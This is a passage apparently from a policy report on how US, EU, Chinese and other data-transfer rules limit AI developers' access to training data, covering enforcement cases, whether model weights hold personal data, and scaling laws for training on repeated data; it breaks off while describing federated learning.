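Access to an algorithm trained on bulk sensitive data is not, by itself, access to that data. The department made this clearer in response to comments on another example, about evasion. In that example, an American gaming company licenses an algorithm to the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern so that the parent can access the personal data used to train it. The draft referred to training data "contained in the algorithm". A commenter objected that algorithms don't contain their training data, and the department removed the phrase. It agreed that the core question was whether the model could reveal the data.

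An American company could therefore train a tumour-detection model on a million Americans' scans and license it to a hospital in Beijing, so long as nobody could recover the scans from the model. Because the rule protects the records but not the abilities a developer gets from them, it addresses the exploitation claim in the adversary-AI argument but not the training claim.

The test is also hard to apply. A developer can show that a model discloses records by finding a prompt that works, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists. The chatbot example gives no testing method and no threshold for how many people's records a user must be able to extract. One commenter pointed out that researchers were still studying how to stop models from reproducing sensitive data, and asked for liability only where a company actually knew its model did this, but the department kept the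 "should have known" standard. How the rule applies is less clear when a company gives away the files of a model that discloses records, since data brokerage requires a commercial transaction.

### A web corpus, a hospital archive and a labelling contract

A Chinese developer could still obtain much of the web text it wants for pretraining under the rule. The rule excludes personal data that is lawfully available to the public from government records or widely distributed media, including open-access repositories. This exclusion applies to all six kinds of sensitive personal data, so a newspaper report about a senator's heart surgery is excluded even though it contains health information. Much of the rest of a web corpus, such as computer code and encyclopaedia articles, isn't sensitive personal data. The rule also excludes expressive material, so an American publisher could sell the developer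 its whole archive of novels.

Even without these exclusions, the rule would rarely apply to pretraining text. A developer that scrapes American websites from Shanghai makes no deal with a US person, and someone who downloads a free collection such as FineWeb pays nobody. Most pretraining text is therefore as available to Chinese developers as it was before April 2025. The exclusion for public data covers only data that is lawfully public, so it does not cover stolen records. An American company that sold a Chinese customer a web corpus could break the rule if it knew, or should have known, that the corpus included a leaked file on more than 10,000 patients. The department has said it may consider extending the rule to scraping.

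If an American hospital held scans of 40,000 patients, the rule would prohibit it from licensing them to a Chinese company to train a diagnostic model. The archive exceeds the threshold for health data, and the licence would count as data brokerage, even if the hospital removed the patients' names. The hospital could license the archive to a German developer if the contract barred the developer from passing it on. It could also store the scans with a Chinese cloud company if it met the security requirements and kept sole control of the encryption key. But if the archive included genetic test results for more than 100 patients, the hospital couldn't pay a Chinese laboratory to analyse those results, however good the security was.

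The rule can most plausibly affect training that uses private data of this kind, but the Chinese company still has other options. Four hospitals could each license it scans of 9,000 patients, for a total of 36,000 people, without any hospital reaching the threshold. A joint research project in which nobody pays would generally fall outside the rule. The hospital could also train the model itself and license it to the company, if the model couldn't reproduce the scans.

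Labelling contracts fall in between. Labellers mark up examples for a model to learn from, for instance by outlining tumours or rating a chatbot's answers. When an American developer hires a labelling firm in China, the contract is a vendor agreement, and the restrictions depend on the material sent. The developer can freely send code, mathematics problems or public web text. If it sends medical records of 20,000 Americans, it must meet CISA's requirements, so the labellers may see only a version they can't link to individuals. That could work for outlining tumours, because the labeller needs the image but not the patient's name. It would be much harder with doctors' notes, where a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

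The department acknowledged that its requirements amount to a ban when a vendor can't do the job without seeing linkable data, and it expected such cases to be "relatively rare". That may be true of vendors in general, but it seems optimistic for labelling, because labellers have to look at the data. A developer facing such a ban would probably hire a firm in another country.

American firms also build specialised datasets for AI developers, and Chinese laboratories buy such finished data and use it in their models, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). Dagher argues that policymakers can use existing law to stop the sales. The Data Security Program would be poorly suited to stopping most of these sales, because it protects records such as people's medical histories and movements, which a set of programming exercises doesn't contain. Such a set may still be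 worth more to a developer than many of the records that the rule protects.

### The 2024 act on data brokers

Congress had passed a narrower law in April 2024, in the same package as the law on TikTok. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act bars data brokers from selling, licensing or otherwise transferring Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

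Licata explains that the act applies to brokers that sell data they didn't collect themselves. The hospital with 40,000 scans would therefore not be a broker under the act, and an archive without names might not be identifiable data. The Justice Department's rule covers both situations, and it also restricts transfers to Cuba and Venezuela. But the act is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it, while a president can revoke the executive order behind the rule.

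### Guidance and enforcement since April 2025

The department published a compliance guide and answers to common questions three days after the rule took effect. It also announced 90 days of leniency in civil enforcement, until 8 July 2025, according to the law firm Troutman's *DOJ's Latest Guidance on the Data Security Program* (2025). A correcting amendment followed on 18 April, and the department updated its answers in September. Requirements to conduct due diligence and audits and to file certain reports began in early October. Wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

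Little enforcement has followed. Licata wrote in August 2026 that the programme had been largely inert since the guidance of April 2025 and that there had been no civil enforcement actions yet. The administration requested no money for it in the 2027 budget, though the department had estimated that the programme needed about $15 million a year. By comparison, Congress authorised $150 million for each of 2026 and 2027 for the Treasury's controls on American investment abroad. Licata helped to run the programme and wants Congress to fund it and write it into law, so he isn't neutral, but the budget figures support his account. He also reports speculation that the department wants to keep criminal enforcement and hand licensing, advisory opinions and civil cases to another agency.

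Some brokers report that they still deal with buyers from the countries the act names. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, identified 33 brokers that had told California's authorities they sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025. California's term covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and entities based there. The filings don't establish that anyone broke federal law, since some of the data may have been legal to sell and some sales may have happened before the rule took effect.

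In April 2026, a year after the rule took effect, US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. The reports support the claim that rivals exploit such data, but Licata doesn't identify who sold it or specify whether the seller was an American company that the rule could have stopped.

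## How do the EU, China and other states restrict data leaving?

The Justice Department's rule restricts data transfers to six countries and leaves transfers to the rest of the world mostly open. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts transfers of personal data to every country outside the European Economic Area (the Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Such data may leave the area only if one of several legal conditions is met. The aim is to stop companies from escaping European privacy law by moving the data. China's restrictions serve both privacy and national security, and Russia requires domestic storage. None of the three systems depends on the argument that adversaries could use the data for AI, but each can keep an AI developer from obtaining another country's data.

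### Adequacy, contracts and the Schrems cases

The GDPR covers information about any identifiable living person, in any quantity. Even a single patient's scan is covered, including one labelled with a code number if someone can reasonably link the code to the patient. The GDPR does not cover material that isn't about identifiable people, such as computer code and mathematics problems.

The easiest way to send personal data abroad is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects such data well enough to receive it without further safeguards. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) listed fifteen countries and territories with such a decision, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China, India or Malaysia.

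For other destinations, most companies use standard contractual clauses written by the Commission. The recipient promises to protect the data roughly as European law would, and the people whose data is transferred can enforce many of these promises. Corporate groups can adopt binding internal rules instead. Exceptions, such as a person's explicit consent, are also available, but regulators read them narrowly, and they are better suited to transfers like the details of a hotel booking than to a training set.

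A contract doesn't bind the recipient's government, and this was decisive in two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. In 2015 the court struck down Safe Harbour, the first EU–US arrangement. In *Schrems II* (2020) it struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance law went further than necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. It upheld the standard clauses but required exporters to check whether the destination's law and practice allow the recipient to comply with them. If they don't, the exporter must add protections that make up for the shortfall or stop sending the data.

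Lawyers call this check a transfer impact assessment. It tests whether the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the Union, and a company that gets it wrong can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard clauses.

The assessment is particularly difficult for AI training, which normally requires readable data. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published recommendations on extra protections. Encryption works if the recipient only stores the data and the key stays in Europe. But if the recipient needs to read the data and its government has excessive powers to demand it, the board could not think of a technical measure that would be enough. Replacing names with codes can help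 if only the exporter can match the codes to names and the authorities abroad can't identify people from what remains, which is more realistic for a chest scan than for a doctor's letter.

If a Shanghai company rented chips in Malaysia to train a model on a German hospital's scans, the hospital would need standard contractual clauses, because Malaysia has no EU adequacy decision. The hospital would also have to assess Malaysian law and, if the company's engineers could open the scans from Shanghai, Chinese law as well, even though the chips are in Malaysia.

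### The EU–US framework in late 2026

Most of the big American AI developers depend on a third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of July 2023. American companies commit to privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, and a new Data Protection Review Court hears Europeans' complaints about American intelligence agencies. The adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined.

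Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

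A second threat to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework came from the US Supreme Court, which upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The framework refers expressly to the FTC's independence. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, treated the ruling as fatal to the framework in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework in July 2026. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reported on 19 November 2026 that officials on both sides saw no practical effect. By then more than 3,700 organisations had joined the framework, Latombe's appeal was still pending, and Schrems's lawyers had been drafting a new challenge. The framework remains valid, but its two predecessors also looked settled until the EU Court of Justice struck them down.

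Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official responsible for data flows, said the Supreme Court's ruling doesn't affect the other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. That is right as far as the FTC is concerned. But standard clauses would be harder to rely on if the Court of Justice found fault with American surveillance again, because exporters using them have to assess the same surveillance law.

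### TikTok and DeepSeek

The Irish case against TikTok is the fullest application of these rules to China. The company kept European users' data on servers in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China accessed it remotely. The Irish Data Protection Commission treated that access as a transfer to China. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025), the case was the first to enforce the transfer rules over transfers to China and the first to enforce them over remote access rather than storage.

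TikTok had signed standard contractual clauses and argued that China's surveillance laws didn't reach data that staff in China only viewed remotely. But its own assessment described how parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, fell short of European standards. The regulator didn't have to show that any Chinese agency had looked at the data, because TikTok had to demonstrate equivalent protection and had failed to. The regulator fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and another €45 million for not telling users about them properly, and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months.

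The case also shows how much regulators rely on what companies tell them. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had said that it stored no European data in China. In April 2025, weeks before the decision, it admitted that in February it had found some stored there. The Irish regulator opened a second inquiry in July.

In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the finding and the large fine, which gave Europe a clear precedent, but sent the suspension order back to the regulator. The court did so on procedural grounds, and the regulator promised a decision "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that TikTok could keep moving data to China in the meantime. No ban was therefore in force five years after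 the inquiry began.

Regulators moved faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular in January 2025 and stored users' conversations in China. Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where the data was stored. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator rejected this because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

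In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its transfers to China into line with the GDPR or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They had to review the report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app. Kamp's legal basis is debatable. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a person who gives their own data directly to a foreign company isn't making a "transfer", because there is no exporter. Kamp's case relied on DeepSeek passing the data on to processors in China.

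DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, which has its own transfer rules. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, and new downloads resumed in April.

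All of these actions concerned DeepSeek's own online service. A German company that downloads the published model and runs it on a server in Frankfurt sends no data to China, so regulators have no reason to object under the transfer rules.

### China's three routes

China restricts data exports through the Cybersecurity Law (2017), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). Under the third, companies have three ways to send personal data abroad.

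- In a *security assessment*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the export in advance. It looks at the purpose, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the recipient's safeguards and the law of the destination, and an approval lasts three years.
- Under the *standard contract*, the exporter signs the CAC's text with the recipient, assesses the risks itself and files both documents with the provincial office.
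- For *certification*, an accredited body checks the exporter's handling of the data. Detailed rules for this route took effect only on 1 January 2026.

Organizations that use the EU's standard contractual clauses to send data abroad don't have to file them with a regulator, and ordinary transfers under them need no prior approval. In China, the government reviews larger data exports before they happen.

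By 2024 foreign companies were complaining loudly about the burden, and the economy needed investment. The CAC's Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows, in force since 22 March 2024, raised the thresholds and created exemptions. Companies now count the people whose data they have exported since 1 January of the current year:

| What the company exports | What it needs |
|---|---|
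| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

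Before the 2024 provisions, a company needed a security assessment if it exported the ordinary personal data of 100,000 people within a period of up to two years. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, still need one to export almost any personal data. The provisions also exempt data that a company must send to carry out a customer's contract, such as a flight booking, and staff data that a multinational needs to manage its employees.

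Those exemptions do little for AI training, because training a model on a flight booking isn't necessary to make the booking. Medical records are sensitive data, so a Shanghai hospital that wanted to send 40,000 patients' scans to a developer in Boston would need the CAC's approval. For 9,000 patients' scans, it could use the standard contract. The American threshold for health data is also 10,000 people, but the US prohibits sales above it and requires no paperwork for sales below it.

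#### Important data

China's category of "important data" has no European counterpart. Chinese regulations define it as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Data that isn't about individuals can qualify, such as detailed maps, geological surveys and the operating data of a power grid, and so can a large enough collection of personal records. The 2021 rules for the car industry include video of a vehicle's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, which developers of self-driving cars collect.

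The definition of important data is so vague that companies used to worry about exporting it unknowingly. The 2024 provisions eased this worry. A company doesn't have to treat its data as important unless a ministry or local authority has told the company that it is or published a notice saying so. Free-trade zones can also publish "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes, and all other data may leave the zone freely. Beijing's first list, from 2024, has a section on AI.

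The CAC approves some data transfers after a security assessment. In April 2025 it reported that it had completed 298 assessments, 44 of which involved important data. Seven of those 44 applications failed. The CAC cleared 325 of the 509 separate items of important data in the 44 applications. These figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected a refusal, so they probably make the system look more permissive than it is.

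China has separate rules restricting foreign organisations' access to Chinese people's genetic material and data. Since 2023, the health authorities have required a security review before an organisation gives foreigners genome sequences of more than 500 people. The United States has a similar limit of 100 genomes, and the two governments give similar reasons.

#### Data that only passes through

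The 2024 provisions exempt personal data collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, as long as nobody adds personal or important data from inside China. A labelling firm in Shenzhen, for example, could outline tumours on scans from a hospital in Jakarta and return the files without an assessment, a contract filing or a certificate. The exemption protects China's data-processing industry, which would lose foreign customers if their data might not be allowed back out.

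The exemption lifts only China's restrictions on exporting the data. A German hospital would still have to satisfy the GDPR before sending the scans to Shenzhen. A firm that mixed the foreign scans with those of Chinese patients would also lose the exemption for the combined dataset. This is a drawback for developers, who usually mix sources to make a training set more varied.

### India, Russia and Vietnam

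India's system is lighter. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to go to any country that the government has not restricted by notice, which is the reverse of Europe's default. Under the detailed rules, issued in November 2025, the main duties take effect in May 2027. The rules also let the government set conditions on giving data to foreign states and order the largest data holders to keep specified categories in India. Some sectors have stricter rules. For example, the central bank has required payment companies since 2018 to store their Indian payment data only in India.

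Russia has stricter localisation rules. Since 2015, companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data have had to store it in databases in Russia, and an amendment in force since 1 July 2025 forbids them to use foreign databases when they collect it. They may then send a copy abroad if they first notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, which can prohibit the transfer. The localisation rule therefore does more to keep a copy in Russia than to stop data from leaving, and a foreign developer can in principle train on the exported copy.

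Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a company to file an assessment with the authorities within 60 days of its first transfer of personal data abroad. A company that breaches the transfer rules can be fined up to 5 per cent of its previous year's revenue.

### Permission to train is a separate question

Rules on sending data abroad are separate from rules on using it for training, though the two are often confused. In Europe, a developer always needs a legal basis for training on personal data, but it needs a transfer tool only if the data goes abroad. A French company that trains on French patients' records in France has to follow only the training rules, while a company that sends its payroll to an accountant in India has to follow only the transfer rules. Meta has to follow both because it trains on Europeans' posts and runs much of its business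 from California.

The usual legal basis for training is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. A German consumer association tried to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction in May 2025, partly because users could object and Meta had taken steps to limit the intrusion. The ruling covered training and did not authorize sending personal data to China.

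The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write this basis into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states at first resisted, and a draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October, the member states agreed on a position that includes a version of it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Companies could develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and people would keep a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

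KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the article would mainly settle a legal dispute. *AI*, by the campaign group noyb, calls the change "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The proposal is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. Even if the article passes unchanged, a developer in Shanghai with a legitimate interest would still need a lawful way to transfer the data out of Europe.

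Another part of the package could have affected transfers more. The Commission wanted to define personal data relative to whoever holds it, so that coded records might not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. A hospital might then argue that coded scans stop being personal data once they reach a developer abroad. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* considers the Commission's approach right in principle. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected, and that the Council kept the present definition and added standards for pseudonymisation.

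China draws the same distinction between training and export. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers of public services to use lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for personal data in training sets. These requirements apply even to a model trained entirely within China. India's data protection act doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so developers there are much freer to train on social media posts than developers in Europe.

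### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

A model can sometimes reproduce its training data, so European regulators have to decide whether its parameters (weights) contain personal data. If they do, sending the model abroad is a data transfer. Otherwise, a company can train a model in Europe and export it freely.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper. He argued that a language model stores statistical relations between fragments of words that no longer connect to any individual. He concluded that the law applies to the training data and to what users type in and get out, but not to the stored model.

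The EDPB didn't accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must examine each one separately. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

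A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document that claim. The opinion suggests evidence such as how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether it used techniques that limit what a model can memorise, and how the model performed in tests against known attacks. These attacks include attempts to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set and attempts to reconstruct the record. If the developer can't show that it took effective measures, the regulator may conclude that it hasn't met its obligations. A model built to produce information about particular people, for instance by imitating a named person's voice, can't be anonymous.

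The Hamburg argument is weak when a model reproduces its training data, because a memorised address presumably comes from the weights. But the "insignificant" threshold has no numerical value and new attacks keep appearing, so an unchanged model that passes this year might fail next year. Published weights are the hardest case, since a developer can block suspicious queries to an online service but can't supervise what people do with a downloaded copy.

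The Court of Justice later held in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) that coded data isn't automatically personal for everyone who has it. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. In that case, an EU agency had sent coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key itself. By analogy, model weights might be personal data for a developer who still has the training set and anonymous for a customer who doesn't. That would help the seller of a tumour-detection model, but it would help much less with a chatbot that produces full names, because the customer can read them without a key.

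Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, since simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights didn't store the photographs. These rulings don't bind data protection authorities, and the facts differed, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's in treating what users can extract from a model as evidence of what it contains.

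If a developer trains a model in Germany on the German hospital's scans and the model passes the EDPB's test, the developer can sell the weights to a clinic in Beijing without standard clauses or an assessment of Chinese law. If the model fails, the developer faces the assessment that TikTok couldn't pass. The American rule also depends on what users can extract, but it applies only above its thresholds for bulk data, while a model fails the European test if there is a significant chance of extracting even one patient's data.

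Publishing the weights openly might be easier than selling them to one customer. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a woman who put personal data on a web page hosted in the Union had not transferred it to other countries, even though anyone there could open the page. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor and had private home pages in mind, so a developer who relied on the ruling for model files would be taking a risk. Publication would still need its own legal basis.

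China's 2024 provisions do not mention models, but Beijing can restrict the export of some under its list of controlled technologies, which has included certain algorithms, such as those for personalised recommendations, since 2020. The GDPR places no comparable restriction on a European developer that exports anonymous weights. The same is true for a Chinese developer that sends its model to Germany, trains it there on a hospital's scans and takes the new weights home, provided that nobody can recover the patients' data from them.

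## Do limits on data transfer reduce what a model can learn from?

Limits on data transfer have probably made little difference to general language models. These models learn mostly from public text, which transfer rules rarely cover, and a developer who loses some data can partly make up for it with more computing power or another model's outputs. The rules matter more for specialised models, because a developer who needs foreign medical scans or driving video may find no good substitute. The evidence for both conclusions is indirect, because economists have measured how European privacy law changed the amount of data that firms store, not what AI models learned.

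### Which training data the rules cover

| Training data | Do transfer rules restrict it? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Rarely | Seldom needed, since anyone can copy the text |
| Licensed books and articles | Rarely; copyright and contracts matter more | Usually, from other publishers |
| Conversations with users | Often, if one company passes them to another abroad | Partly: the developer's own users, or invented conversations |
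| Health records and scans | Yes, in the US, the EU and China | Good for patients at home, weaker for patients abroad |
| Genomes | Yes, with very low thresholds in the US and China | Poor for populations that are rare at home |
| Financial records | Yes, and India requires domestic storage of payment data | Poor for a model meant for a foreign market |
| Location traces | Yes, above 1,000 devices in the US | None, if the aim is to follow particular people |
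| Driving video | Yes in China, and in the EU if people are identifiable | Partly: simulation, or test cars in the country |

Public text can contain personal data, as a web page about a named French doctor does, so the GDPR may apply to a developer who trains on it. But the GDPR's transfer rules are hard to apply when a developer in Shanghai copies the page directly, because no European company is exporting it.

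Conversations with a chatbot are useful training material because they show what people ask for and where the model fails. The American rule does little to stop a company from collecting them from its own users abroad. Buying another company's logs is riskier, because logs in which 10,000 users mention their illnesses reach the threshold for health data.

For more sensitive kinds of data, the effect of transfer limits depends largely on where the developer wants to use the model. A Chinese developer building a tumour detector for Chinese hospitals can train on Chinese patients' scans and loses little. If it wants to sell the detector in Germany, it would benefit from German scans too, because the scanners and patients differ. Genomes are a harder case, because a model can't learn about a variant from domestic data if nobody in the country carries it.

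So the rules are strictest for data that makes up very little of a language model's training text, though that proportion could change. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that computing power is growing faster than the supply of high-quality data, and that the shortage is worse in specialised fields. If they are right, private collections and permission to export them will become more valuable to developers of general-purpose models.

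### What the GDPR did to firms' data

The most detailed measurements come from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, revised in February 2026. They used records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare about 16,300 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones. They compared each European firm with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud services before the GDPR. The main sample runs from July 2015 to March 2020.

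The two groups had followed similar trends until the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the first year afterwards, European firms' data storage fell by 12.9 per cent relative to American firms', and by the second year the gap was 25.7 per cent. The equivalent falls in computing were 7.8 and 15.4 per cent. These figures are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls. The exact second-year falls are about 23 per cent for storage and 14 per cent for computing. Because the falls are relative, a European firm could have stored more every year and still counted towards the decline if American firms were growing faster.

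Demirer and colleagues checked whether firms had moved their data to another provider or to their own servers. They repeated the analysis with firms that used only this provider, and again with start-ups, which seldom own servers. The results were similar.

By one estimate, the GDPR made data 22.4 per cent more expensive to use but raised total production costs by only 0.62 per cent for software firms. The increase was smaller still in services and manufacturing. Total costs rose so little because data is a small part of what firms spend.

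These results don't isolate the effect of the transfer rules. The GDPR also requires firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request, and any of these duties could explain the decline. Demirer and colleagues left out companies with data centres on both sides of the Atlantic so that they could compare firms fully under the GDPR with firms outside it. The excluded companies are the most likely to send data abroad, so the measured decline probably comes mainly from the other duties. Their exclusion also means the study can't show whether multinationals moved data out of Europe.

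This evidence is even less informative about large models. The records show how many gigabytes a firm stored but not what they contained, and the main sample ends before the boom in chatbots. The firms also used data and computing differently from AI developers. When data became 10 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a typical firm reduced its ratio of data to computing by only 3 or 4 per cent. Most firms buy computing to process the data they have, so with less data they need less computing. The developer of a language model can instead use more computing on the same text.

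A study by Zhuo and colleagues (2021), which Demirer and colleagues cite, looks at borders more directly. It found no short-term effect of the GDPR on the creation or termination of internet connections between countries inside and outside the regulation. That is evidence against a sudden separation of networks, but those connections could still have carried less personal data.

The effect also depends on company size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of this research, cites a 2.1 per cent fall in technology firms' profits and concludes that the burden fell on small firms while large ones benefited from the resulting concentration. Demirer and colleagues likewise found smaller cost increases at larger firms. The companies that train the largest models can afford lawyers and separate European data centres, so the average effect probably overstates the effect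 on them. A start-up that wants to train on scans from three countries is less likely to have those resources.

A better test would use an event that changed only the transfer rules, such as the *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, which ended Privacy Shield immediately and left firms' other duties unchanged. Researchers could compare European companies that had relied on Privacy Shield with similar companies that kept their data in Europe. To measure the effect on AI, they would need to compare the models the two groups built as well as their spending on storage.

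### Using the same text more than once

A developer who can't get more data can train on the same data again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that training for about four epochs, or complete passes through a dataset, worked almost as well as training on fresh text. Useful gains continued until about 16 epochs, and the gains ended at around 40.

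Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective data = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R\* is 15, four passes over the same text (R = 3) are worth as much as one pass over 3.7U unique tokens, which is nearly as good as having 4U. Sixteen passes (R = 15) are worth only 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

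On this account, a rule that took away three quarters of a developer's text would do little harm, as long as the remaining quarter was just as varied. The developer would go through it four times in training, and so would process the same number of tokens and use the same compute as before.

Later experiments found a problem with the formula, in which extra passes can become useless but never harmful. A real model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) demonstrated this with a model of 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of text. After enough passes, the model's loss on new text began to rise.

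Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm. They trained hundreds of models with between 15 million and one billion parameters on 50 million to six billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law treats repeated text as if it were fresh and then adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = P × R × N / U

N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The harm is therefore greatest for large models trained on little unique text. In the fuller version, each extra pass through the text does more harm than the one before.

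This changes how a developer short of data should spend its computing. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the widely used Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, gives a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. The new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. They also found that strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70 per cent.

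The 700-million-parameter model had 1.4 parameters for every unique token. If DeepSeek-V3 had lost three quarters of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, it would still have had fewer than 0.2 parameters per unique token, even counting all 671 billion parameters. In the simplest version of the law, training on the remaining text a few times would then do little harm. This extrapolates a long way from models hundreds of times smaller, which, unlike DeepSeek-V3, use every parameter on every token. Still, it suggests that a developer of general models could lose a great deal of text before its models became much worse.

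Repeating the data helps much less with a hospital archive. The dataset is small, the model may be large, and ten more passes through scans from Shanghai won't teach it what a rare disease looks like in patients who were never in the archive. Many developers will be in between, with abundant web text and a little specialist material. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* covers the case where one part of the mixture is unlimited and the others are scarce.

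#### Synthetic data

Developers can also have a model write new training text. In the simplest form, it paraphrases existing documents, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats repetition, paraphrase and distillation as three ways to use extra computing when the supply of original text is fixed. Writing the new text takes computing on top of the training itself, so restricting data increases developers' demand for chips, which is a problem for a government trying to limit both.

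Synthetic data works best when someone can check it. Developers can run generated code against tests and verify generated mathematics with a proof checker, but they can't check an invented medical history in the same way. A generator trained on Chinese patients will mostly produce variations on those patients, so its output doesn't fill the gap left by the transfer rule. A German hospital could train a generator on its own records and export the synthetic ones, but it would have to make sure no real patient was recognisable in them.

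### Moving the model to the data

Federated learning leaves the records where they are and moves the model. Suppose that hospitals in Hamburg, Jakarta and Shanghai want to train a tumour detector together:

1. A coordinator sends each hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans for a while.
3. Each hospital sends back the changes in the parameters, without any scans.
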